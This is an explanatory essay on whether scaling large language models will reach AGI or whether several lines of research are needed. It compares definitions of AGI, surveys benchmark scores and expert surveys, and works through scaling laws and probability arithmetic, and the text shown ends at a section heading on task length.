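# Will large language models lead to AGI, or will it take several lines of research?

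## What do people mean by AGI, and what is an LLM today?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train them first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use LLMs, most of which now take images as well as text. Researchers disagree about whether better LLMs will become AGI, whether LLMs must be combined with advances from other lines of research, or whether something else must replace them. Much of that disagreement comes from people using the two terms differently.

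Mark Gubrud first used "AGI" in 1997, for systems that rival the brain and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently in 2001. The meaning has drifted since. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. Legg called such declarations premature that same month, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

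### Four kinds of definition

The most common kind of definition is based on breadth of ability. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They propose giving an AI system and a representative sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, then recording what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost anyone in it. They expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty would leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored over ten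 domains. They call their target human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI, because they measure general mental abilities and leave out specialised know-how that earns money.

OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Google just rewrote the rules for AGI*). MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes an older version of this idea from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, who wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" based on the jobs people hold. This kind of definition covers any machine that can do the work, however it came to be able to do it.

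François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience. He thought a list of skills tells us little about intelligence, since a developer can train them in one at a time (summarised in Bakshi, 2026, *What General Intelligence Requires*). How little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill is usually called sample efficiency. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the term was fashionable, holds a similar view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and that it would have read far less than we have and learn much better.

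The fourth kind of definition uses levels instead of a single threshold. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on two separate scales, performance and generality. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". The paper placed the leading LLMs of 2023 at "emerging AGI". Separating the scales avoids some confusion, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes the "G" in AGI to mean generality, so he told Musser that AGI arrived when machines started to have language.

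People at the same lab can set quite different standards for AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's own scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Under his proposed test, the system must pass a broad suite of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. "Full AGI" comes later and includes exceptional achievements, such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony.

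Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI on its own for something close to Legg's full version, a system with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports his proposed "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. (*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gives different dates, with knowledge from before 1901 and Einstein's papers of 1905.) *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes him as also asking for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to invent hypotheses. He says a program can play Go at a world-champion level, but asks whether it could have invented the game. Legg's and Hassabis's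 dates for AGI therefore refer to different events.

Both standards have critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about LLMs, objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that an earlier Legg definition, based on typical human performance, shifted AGI to a much easier target. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes the opposite complaint about requiring a machine to derive general relativity, which almost nobody could do. It objects to presenting AGI as a human-level milestone and then declaring it distant because machines fail a test that nearly all humans would fail too. Hassabis could reasonably reply that human brains as a kind have produced relativity, so a machine that never could would lack something that brains have. But that reply compares machines with the human species rather than with an individual person.

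An imagined system called Clerk illustrates the differences. Clerk works only through a computer. Its developers have trained it in advance for nearly every desk job, and it does those jobs better than the people who used to hold them. In this example, those jobs make up most of the economy by value. Clerk also beats the typical skilled adult at reasoning, writing, planning and dealing with people. But it needs thousands of practice rounds to learn a new card game that a person can learn in an afternoon, and it has never produced an original scientific idea.

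| Standard | Result for Clerk | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth, as in Burnell and colleagues | Fails | Scores below the median adult on learning |
| Economic usefulness, as in OpenAI's definition | Passes | Does most valuable work better than people |
| Efficiency in learning new skills, as in Chollet | Fails | Needs far more practice than a person |
| Graded levels, as in Morris and colleagues | Probably "competent" | Strong on most tasks, with learning counting against it |
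| Legg's minimal AGI | Fails | Testers would soon find the card-game problem |
| Hassabis's standard | Fails | Slow learning, and no original theory |

Clerk's results differ across these definitions mostly because slow learning matters more under some than others. It is disqualifying under some, a minor flaw under the ladder, and irrelevant to the economic definition as long as jobs stay the same. If jobs changed every month, Clerk would start failing the economic definition too, so the definitions are less independent than they look. From here on, "AGI" without a qualifier means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, which Clerk does not.

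Some forecasters avoid the term AGI and date narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A software-only intelligence explosion might occur between the two, with AI improving AI software at a rapidly accelerating rate while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. A common measure of current systems is the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A median forecast is the date by which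 a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall years after the single most likely year if the forecaster also gives some weight to very late dates.

### How developers build an LLM system

Building an LLM starts with pretraining. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (In symbols, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token.) Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar and also a good deal about the world, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well takes more than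 grammar. Scaling means increasing the computing power, data or model size used in a process like this without changing the basic method.

A pretrained network continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often an automatic check that a program runs, a number matches the correct answer, or a proof is valid. Mathematics and coding have plenty of such checks, but tasks like writing a strategy memo don't.

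A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but developers can still improve its answers by using more computation when it answers. One way is to have the model write out intermediate reasoning first. Each token of that reasoning requires another pass through the network, so longer reasoning uses more computation. A system can also make several attempts and keep the best.

The next layer is ordinary software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness and gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Suppose a user asks such a system to repair a web shop's broken checkout page. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to run the shop's tests. The harness runs them and adds the error message to the text, and the model outputs a change to the code. This repeats until the tests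 pass or the budget runs out.

The harness also supplies most of what looks like memory. On its own, an LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works only from the text it is given, which has a maximum length called the context window. So the system saves notes to files and reloads them when they seem relevant. Continual learning is a stronger ability, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training without losing earlier knowledge and skill. People disagree about whether a good enough system of notes could amount to the same thing.

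Developers also run agents in teams. One agent divides up a large job, others work on the pieces in parallel, and another may check the results. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may come from societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model.

### The text predictor or the whole system?

"LLM" can mean the text predictor alone or everything just described. Even van Duijn and colleagues, in a textbook on the subject, apply the term "pragmatically", sometimes to language-only systems and sometimes to any large model of the same family that handles code, images or tool commands.

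The same model can score very differently depending on its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's report. Someone who wants to know what "the LLM" can do has to decide which score to use. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, partly because outsiders often can't separate its parts and partly because the bare model no longer resembles what people use. They concede that this gives a model credit for its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

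The AGI Society rightly points out that what several systems have done together is not necessarily something any one of them can do. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

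Many arguments about LLMs end once the speakers say what they mean by "LLM". "LLMs can't remember yesterday" is true of the network but not of a system that keeps notes. "LLMs just predict text" describes pretraining well but leaves out reinforcement learning. From here on, "LLM" means the trained network, and "LLM system" means the network with its harness, tools, notes and any other agents it works with.

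### Three positions

The first position is that scaling the present method is enough to reach AGI. Its holders believe the method already has the essential components, and that more resources for pretraining, RL and reasoning will close the remaining gaps with only routine refinements. They don't claim that today's models are already AGI. Bakshi rejects this view but states it fairly, allowing for "architectural refinements", and names its two main supports. One is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than human insight built in by hand. The other is the finding by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 that performance improves with scale along a regular mathematical curve.

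The second position is that LLMs are the core of a future AGI but need further advances. Its supporters accept that LLMs supply language, knowledge and much of the reasoning, but they think at least one important ability won't come from scale. Candidates include continual learning, reliability on unfamiliar work, and a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Each candidate has its own research strand, a line of work aimed at one ability or method. The bottleneck is the candidate that most limits progress at a given moment, though the term can also refer to a scarce resource, such as data. Hassabis's complaints about inconsistency and missing inventiveness fit this position.

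The third position is that a different architecture must replace LLMs. People who hold it can accept that LLMs are useful, and even superhuman at some tasks. But they argue that learning to predict text is the wrong foundation for general intelligence, so repairs will keep exposing new gaps, and AGI will come from a system built to learn in some other way. Bach's call for a compact system that learns much more from much less points in this direction, though it doesn't by itself establish which architecture would make that possible.

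The line between scaling the present method and making a further advance is blurry. RL on reasoning problems would have counted as a further advance in 2022, but it is now part of the method that people propose to scale. If people keep relabelling new advances as scaling, the claim that scaling is enough for AGI can never be disproved, so "the present method" has to mean the method as of late 2026.

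The second and third positions are similarly hard to tell apart. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, allows that an LLM could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produced them, and proposes world models to supply the missing grounding. If that combination worked, one camp would call it an LLM with a world model attached and the other would call it a world model with an LLM as its language interface, so it would be more useful to ask which part did the learning.

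## Why might general intelligence need several lines of research?

People who think AGI will take several lines of research usually argue that general intelligence needs several distinct abilities, that present systems lack some of them, and that scaling the present method won't supply the missing ones. They conclude that researchers will need separate advances to produce them.

Gary Marcus made an early version of this argument when the main successes of neural networks were in recognising faces and speech and in playing board games. According to O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, he said these were all one kind of problem, while "intelligence is many kinds of problems". He thought common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning might need other paradigms.

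The three premises imply that AGI needs something besides scaling, but that could be a single advance. For example, one new training method might fix memory, planning and slow learning together. The argument for several lines of research therefore needs a fourth premise, that no single advance would supply everything that is missing. People seldom state this premise, and it is probably the weakest of the four.

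### Is general intelligence several abilities?

The best-developed list of human mental abilities comes from psychologists who study test scores. They give many people many tests and group the tests on which the same people tend to do well. A century of this work led to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is a general factor, included because people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others.

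Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using ten domains from the middle layer. Each domain counts for 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. They adapted human tests to check the underlying abilities one at a time, because an AI can sometimes pass an ordinary benchmark by using a strength to make up for a weakness.

The theory doesn't determine which abilities belong on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains back to a standard list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor skill half of its generality score, with four cognitive domains sharing the other half. An AI with perfect reasoning and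 no body could reach 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme but only 50% under this one.

Differences between people also make a strict list of required abilities awkward. A woman born blind would score close to zero on visual processing, yet nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. A man who couldn't form new long-term memories is a harder case, since he might reason perfectly well but be unable to learn a new job. Some abilities therefore seem much more necessary than others, and a scheme that weights them all equally doesn't reflect that.

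Bakshi has a much longer list and, unusually, argues directly for the fourth premise. Bakshi examines intelligence through AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and narrows 30 candidates to 23 "structural constraints". One is symbol grounding, the question of whether a model's internal symbols connect to anything besides other symbols. Bakshi argues that the constraints are "mutually non-reducible", an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or database entries, so no physical description picks out all money and nothing else, and economics needs its own terms. Bakshi infers that an advance at one level of description isn't in itself progress at the others, and therefore that no single architectural advance can produce AGI.

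This inference looks wrong. Two abilities can need separate descriptions and still have the same cause. Economics doesn't reduce to biology, but the same evolved brain lets people trade, argue in court and make tools. Similarly, one training process could produce abilities that take several sciences to describe. Bakshi also accepts that some constraints on the list may reduce to others or be solved by architectures that developers are already working on, and fully examines only six of the 23. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a collection of arguments for pessimism, similarly warns that some challenges may be special cases of more general ones. The length of a list is therefore weak evidence of how many advances AGI needs.

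### What do present systems lack?

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, with up to ten percentage points for each domain.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
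| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
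| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The most striking result is that neither model earned a point on any part of long-term memory storage, even though the sample tasks are easy for people. These include recalling an address that the user gave earlier in the day, identifying the main conflict in a film from last weekend, and producing a balance sheet in the format that the user discussed that week.

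The total is a plain sum, so a system with full marks in the other nine domains would score 90% even if it couldn't keep anything it learned. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend reporting the score in each domain along with the total. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power.

Other ways of combining the scores have their own problems. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero whenever any domain scores zero, and so is the lowest domain score. Both would therefore give GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, despite the large improvement from four zeros to one. No single number shows both the progress and the remaining gap well.

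It is less clear how far the zero score for memory applies to LLM systems, as opposed to the bare network. Developers put whole codebases into the context window because the model has no lasting memory, and they attach search tools because its recall is imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and can't support work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience, which would add continual learning to an LLM.

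A tester therefore has to decide whether to let the system use its notes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that psychological theory fixes the domains but leaves the memory conditions, the weights and the rule for adding up scores to the tester. A system that keeps notes could easily find an address it saved yesterday, but remembering how a colleague likes her reports and following that preference without a reminder is harder. Allowing notes might add several points to the total without any change in the model, though probably not all ten.

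The other zeros also need careful interpretation. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a zero for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. But Bakshi cites a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tasks in a large set of theory-of-mind tests. Another 2024 study, by Shapira and colleagues, found that performance fell substantially when testers reworded the problems to trip the models up. A low score here may mean that an ability is fragile rather than absent, which might need a different remedy.

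No later model seems to have an official score. The Hendrycks and colleagues project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, reused the old figures. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to do better, especially on memory, but he doesn't report a measurement. The 57% figure dates from 2025, so it isn't a reliable description of current systems.

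At least one of the gaps, abstract reasoning, has since narrowed a great deal. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues named five barriers that made a score of 100% unlikely within a year: abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, memory for spatial navigation, hallucinations (confidently stated falsehoods) and continual learning. They linked abstract reasoning to the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored high on ARC-AGI-3 and, according to the AGI Society, used fewer actions than the median human. Benchmark puzzles are only part of reasoning, but lasting memory is now a much better example of a missing ability than reasoning is.

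### Would more scaling supply the missing abilities?

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for a report on the future of the field, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

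The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (agents with physical bodies). AAAI warns in its chapter on embodied AI that the respondents who picked that topic were self-selected, and the same concern applies to the questions on AGI.

News reports also changed what the respondents had said. TechSpot described them as doubting that giving current models more computing power and data would lead to AGI. The Decoder's title, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the subject to language models. AAAI's wording covers the scaling of every current approach to AI, not only LLMs, but leaves out anything researchers might add to those approaches.

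This makes the result less useful than it seems for choosing among the positions. Suppose one respondent thinks an LLM with a good long-term memory would be AGI, and another thinks LLMs are a dead end. Both should answer "very unlikely". The 76% figure is evidence against the view that scaling is enough, but it provides almost no evidence about whether LLMs with additions would be enough.

AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when large-scale RL on reasoning problems was new. Some respondents may have counted it as a current approach and others as a further advance. They may also have meant different things by AGI.

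AAAI's survey questions about symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules as a logic program does, come closer to measuring whether respondents think other methods must be added. Respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Of these, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three quarters or more, while 38.2% said a quarter or less. If only those who took the reasoning questions answered, the 61.8% represents around 160 people.

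It is unclear what respondents meant by half. When an LLM writes a long proof and a small program checks it, the program does little of the work, but only its check guarantees that the proof is correct. Only 23.7% of respondents said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% said it must guarantee correct results. Perhaps many of them saw symbolic methods as the practical way to reach human level, but not the only one. AAAI's panel left open whether reasoning at the level of AGI needs breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods, and listed this as a research question.

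In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) gives a reason why scaling would fail. He says that generative models carry "anthropogenic debt" because people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data. This means people have already done most of the problem-solving, and the model has only simple computations left to do. On this view, a larger model would be better at those computations but no better at deciding what the problem is.

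Roitblat's objection has some merit, because developers choose the tasks a model practises on, mostly ones that a program can grade. But since early 2025, models have taken on more of the structuring that he assigns to people. For example, an agent may get a vague complaint about a web shop and have to find the fault itself. His objection also applies to the alternative. If researchers designed separate modules for memory, planning and physics and decided how to connect them, the system would depend even more on human design.

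### The bitter lesson

The main reply to the argument that general intelligence needs several lines of research comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He explained that the cost of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to work as if the computing power available to them were constant. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and a general method can use it.

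Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game's structure, but the system that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalls that the researchers who had backed human knowledge "were not good losers" and attributed the result to brute force. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, says the temptation to build in expert knowledge is "extremely seductive", but that search and learning keep outperforming that approach.

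If Sutton is right, a plan to build AGI from separate parts for memory, planning and common sense looks like the chess researchers' mistake on a larger scale. Each part would give a quick improvement, but a general learner with more computing power would then overtake it.

But Sutton's lesson favors general methods over hand-built knowledge, not LLMs over everything else. Predicting human text is one general method. Learning from one's own experience is another, and a version of it that worked better than anything available now would fit the lesson just as well. Researchers would first have to invent that version, as they had to develop search and learning before anyone could scale them. Sutton's argument therefore counts against some lines of research much more than others. It counts against a library of hand-written facts about kitchens, but not against a memory that a system learns to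 use and that improves with more computation.

The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept succeeding but asks which problems this applies to. Chess has exact rules and a computer can search millions of positions quickly, but nobody can run millions of trial versions of a company merger. Scale may also work for problems like mergers, but the history of chess doesn't show that it does.

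### Can one learner acquire several abilities?

Even if intelligence consists of many abilities, one learner might pick them up together, as a child learns many subjects at school. The general factor in human test scores fits this idea, but it describes differences between people and doesn't prove that a single mechanism produces all the abilities.

The history of LLMs supports the reply fairly well. Marcus's list of things that might need other paradigms included common sense and planning, but GPT-5 got full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' subtests for both, and nobody had built a common-sense module. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains. Some of these gains took more than additional training of the same kind, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't process images or sound at all. RL on reasoning problems was also a change of method, but that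 one change probably helped with mathematics, deduction and planning, so researchers seem to need fewer advances than there are abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that the capabilities of many AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. Such a correlation is expected if a single process drives many abilities. But if every model scores zero on an ability, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The studies therefore show that abilities models already have to some degree improve together, but they can't show that scale will produce an ability no model has yet.

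The three domains in which scores did not change between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Part of the speed problem was that GPT-5 processed images and sound slowly, which seems like an ordinary engineering problem. But a larger network with fixed weights still can't store a new experience, so memory is the strongest argument that scaling won't supply everything general intelligence needs. That argument supports the need for only one advance, so anyone who thinks several lines of research are needed has to find others like it.

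### How do several requirements affect the odds?

If AGI needs several advances, the chance of getting them all depends on how correlated they are, as well as on how likely each one is. Suppose it needs four, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, so that success with one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance of getting all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all arrive or none do, the chance is 50%.

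The truth is probably somewhere between. Imagine an even chance that the next decade is a good one for AI research. In a good decade each advance has an 80% chance, and in a bad one 20%. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21%.

This is more than three times the figure for independent advances, because each success makes it more likely that we are in the good decade. After three of the advances have arrived, the chance of the fourth is about 79%.

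Research strands share chips, software and many ideas, so progress in one often helps the others. They can also compete for researchers, since someone working on memory isn't working on planning. If the competition is strong enough, the chance that all four succeed could fall below 6%, and even a chance of zero would be consistent with the individual estimates.

Multiplying probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier successes. The usual mistake, which forecasters sometimes call the multiple-stage fallacy, is to estimate every stage as if the others hadn't happened. The error grows with the number of stages. If 23 requirements, as many as Bakshi has constraints, each get a generous 90% and are treated as independent, the probability of meeting all of them is about 9%. Anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps, because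 few people will give a step 99%, even when success at all the previous steps would justify it.

Multiplying the probabilities of the required advances also leaves out routes that don't need them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some general method makes the four advances unnecessary. Otherwise all four are needed, and because they are independent, the chance of getting them all is 6.25%. The total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625, or 25%, and 20 percentage points of that come from the route that a list of requirements would have omitted. A list can also omit a requirement that nobody has noticed, which would make the product too high.

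Similar reasoning applies to dates. Suppose each of four problems takes five years to solve on average, with exponential waiting times, meaning that the chance of solving an unsolved problem in the coming year stays the same however long people have worked on it. If researchers must solve the problems one after another, they will take 4 × 5 = 20 years on average.

If they work on all four at once, and the waiting times are independent, it is much shorter. With four problems open, the first solution comes after 5/4 years on average. Three are then left, and the next takes 5/3 years, followed by 5/2 and finally 5. The sum is

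5 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 10.4 years.

Nearly half of that time passes after all but one of the problems have been solved. The chance of finishing within ten years is about 56% if researchers work on the problems in parallel and 14% if they work in sequence. For 23 problems of the same difficulty, the averages would be about 19 years in parallel and 115 in sequence. A long list of requirements therefore implies a distant date mainly if the problems have to be solved in order.

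Some of this research may have to happen in sequence. Researchers can't test whether a system manages a six-month project well until it can remember what happened in the first month. But developers don't have to finish work on memory before starting on vision or physical prediction, and separate groups already pursue these at the same time. Someone who thinks AGI needs five more breakthroughs that can be pursued in parallel could therefore reasonably expect it sooner than someone who thinks it needs two hard ones that must come one after the other.

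## How far has scaling language models gone, and what could stop it?

Since 2020, developers have scaled up LLMs' pretraining, their reinforcement learning, and the computation they use while answering. All three have brought fairly predictable gains, but each further gain has cost more than the one before. Scaling can lead to AGI only if developers can afford enough of the remaining gains.

### Scaling laws

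A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to past training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known examples in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured performance by the loss, which is the average of −log *p* that pretraining lowers, calculated on a test text. They found that loss falls as a power of the computing power, *C*:

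L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.095, and for the number of parameters (the network's weights), with an exponent of about 0.076, as long as the other resources aren't in short supply.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Suppose cost rises in proportion to computing power, and a $1 million training run reaches a loss of 3.

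| Cost of the run | Loss | Improvement on the previous run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 3.00 | |
| $10 million | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| $100 million | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| $1 billion | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| $10 billion | 1.89 | 0.23 |

The last step takes a thousand times as much computing power as the first and brings a smaller improvement. Halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) the computing power.

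Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and combined parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) in one formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.85. A developer who runs out of text therefore gains little by making the network bigger.

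We can't tell from this how low the loss must be before a model can, say, run a company's accounts. In the table above, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 5% to 15%, which could mean a modest or an enormous difference in usefulness. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as the Celsius scale does, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" depend on the scale chosen. For example, the same series of models can appear to barely improve on a graph of loss but improve very rapidly on a graph of task length.

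### From pretraining to reasoning

Pretraining drove most of the progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used around 70 times as much training computation as GPT-3. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily as it multiplied the computation used for either RL or answering.

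Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning also have diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) compared the slopes on OpenAI's charts and found that performance rose about half as steeply with RL computation as with computation used while answering. An improvement that took 100 times as much computation while answering would take about 10,000 times as much RL computation. But a developer pays for RL once and for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. No company could afford to spend a thousand times as much on every question, though it might do so for one famous problem in mathematics.

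RL sped up progress, but less than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that greatly scaled-up RL might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt found no very large jumps, although time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, versus 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

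Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and therefore suit reinforcement learning (RL). Progress didn't speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on this setup, but adds that it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

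The move from pretraining to RL and longer reasoning was probably both scaling and new research. Researchers had to find out how to reward reasoning and keep the training stable, and nobody could have got o1 by using GPT-3's recipe with more chips. But the network remained the same general kind, and once the method worked, developers improved it mainly by using more of it. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that LLMs would keep improving as their developers spent more was right, though larger pretraining runs alone were probably not enough.

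A trend line from 2020 to 2026 covers the introduction of RL on reasoning problems, so it already includes at least one new method. Extending it to 2030 assumes either that current methods can still produce large improvements or that another new method will arrive in time. A smooth trend is therefore better evidence for scaling plus the usual flow of research than for scaling alone.

### How long a task can LLM systems complete?

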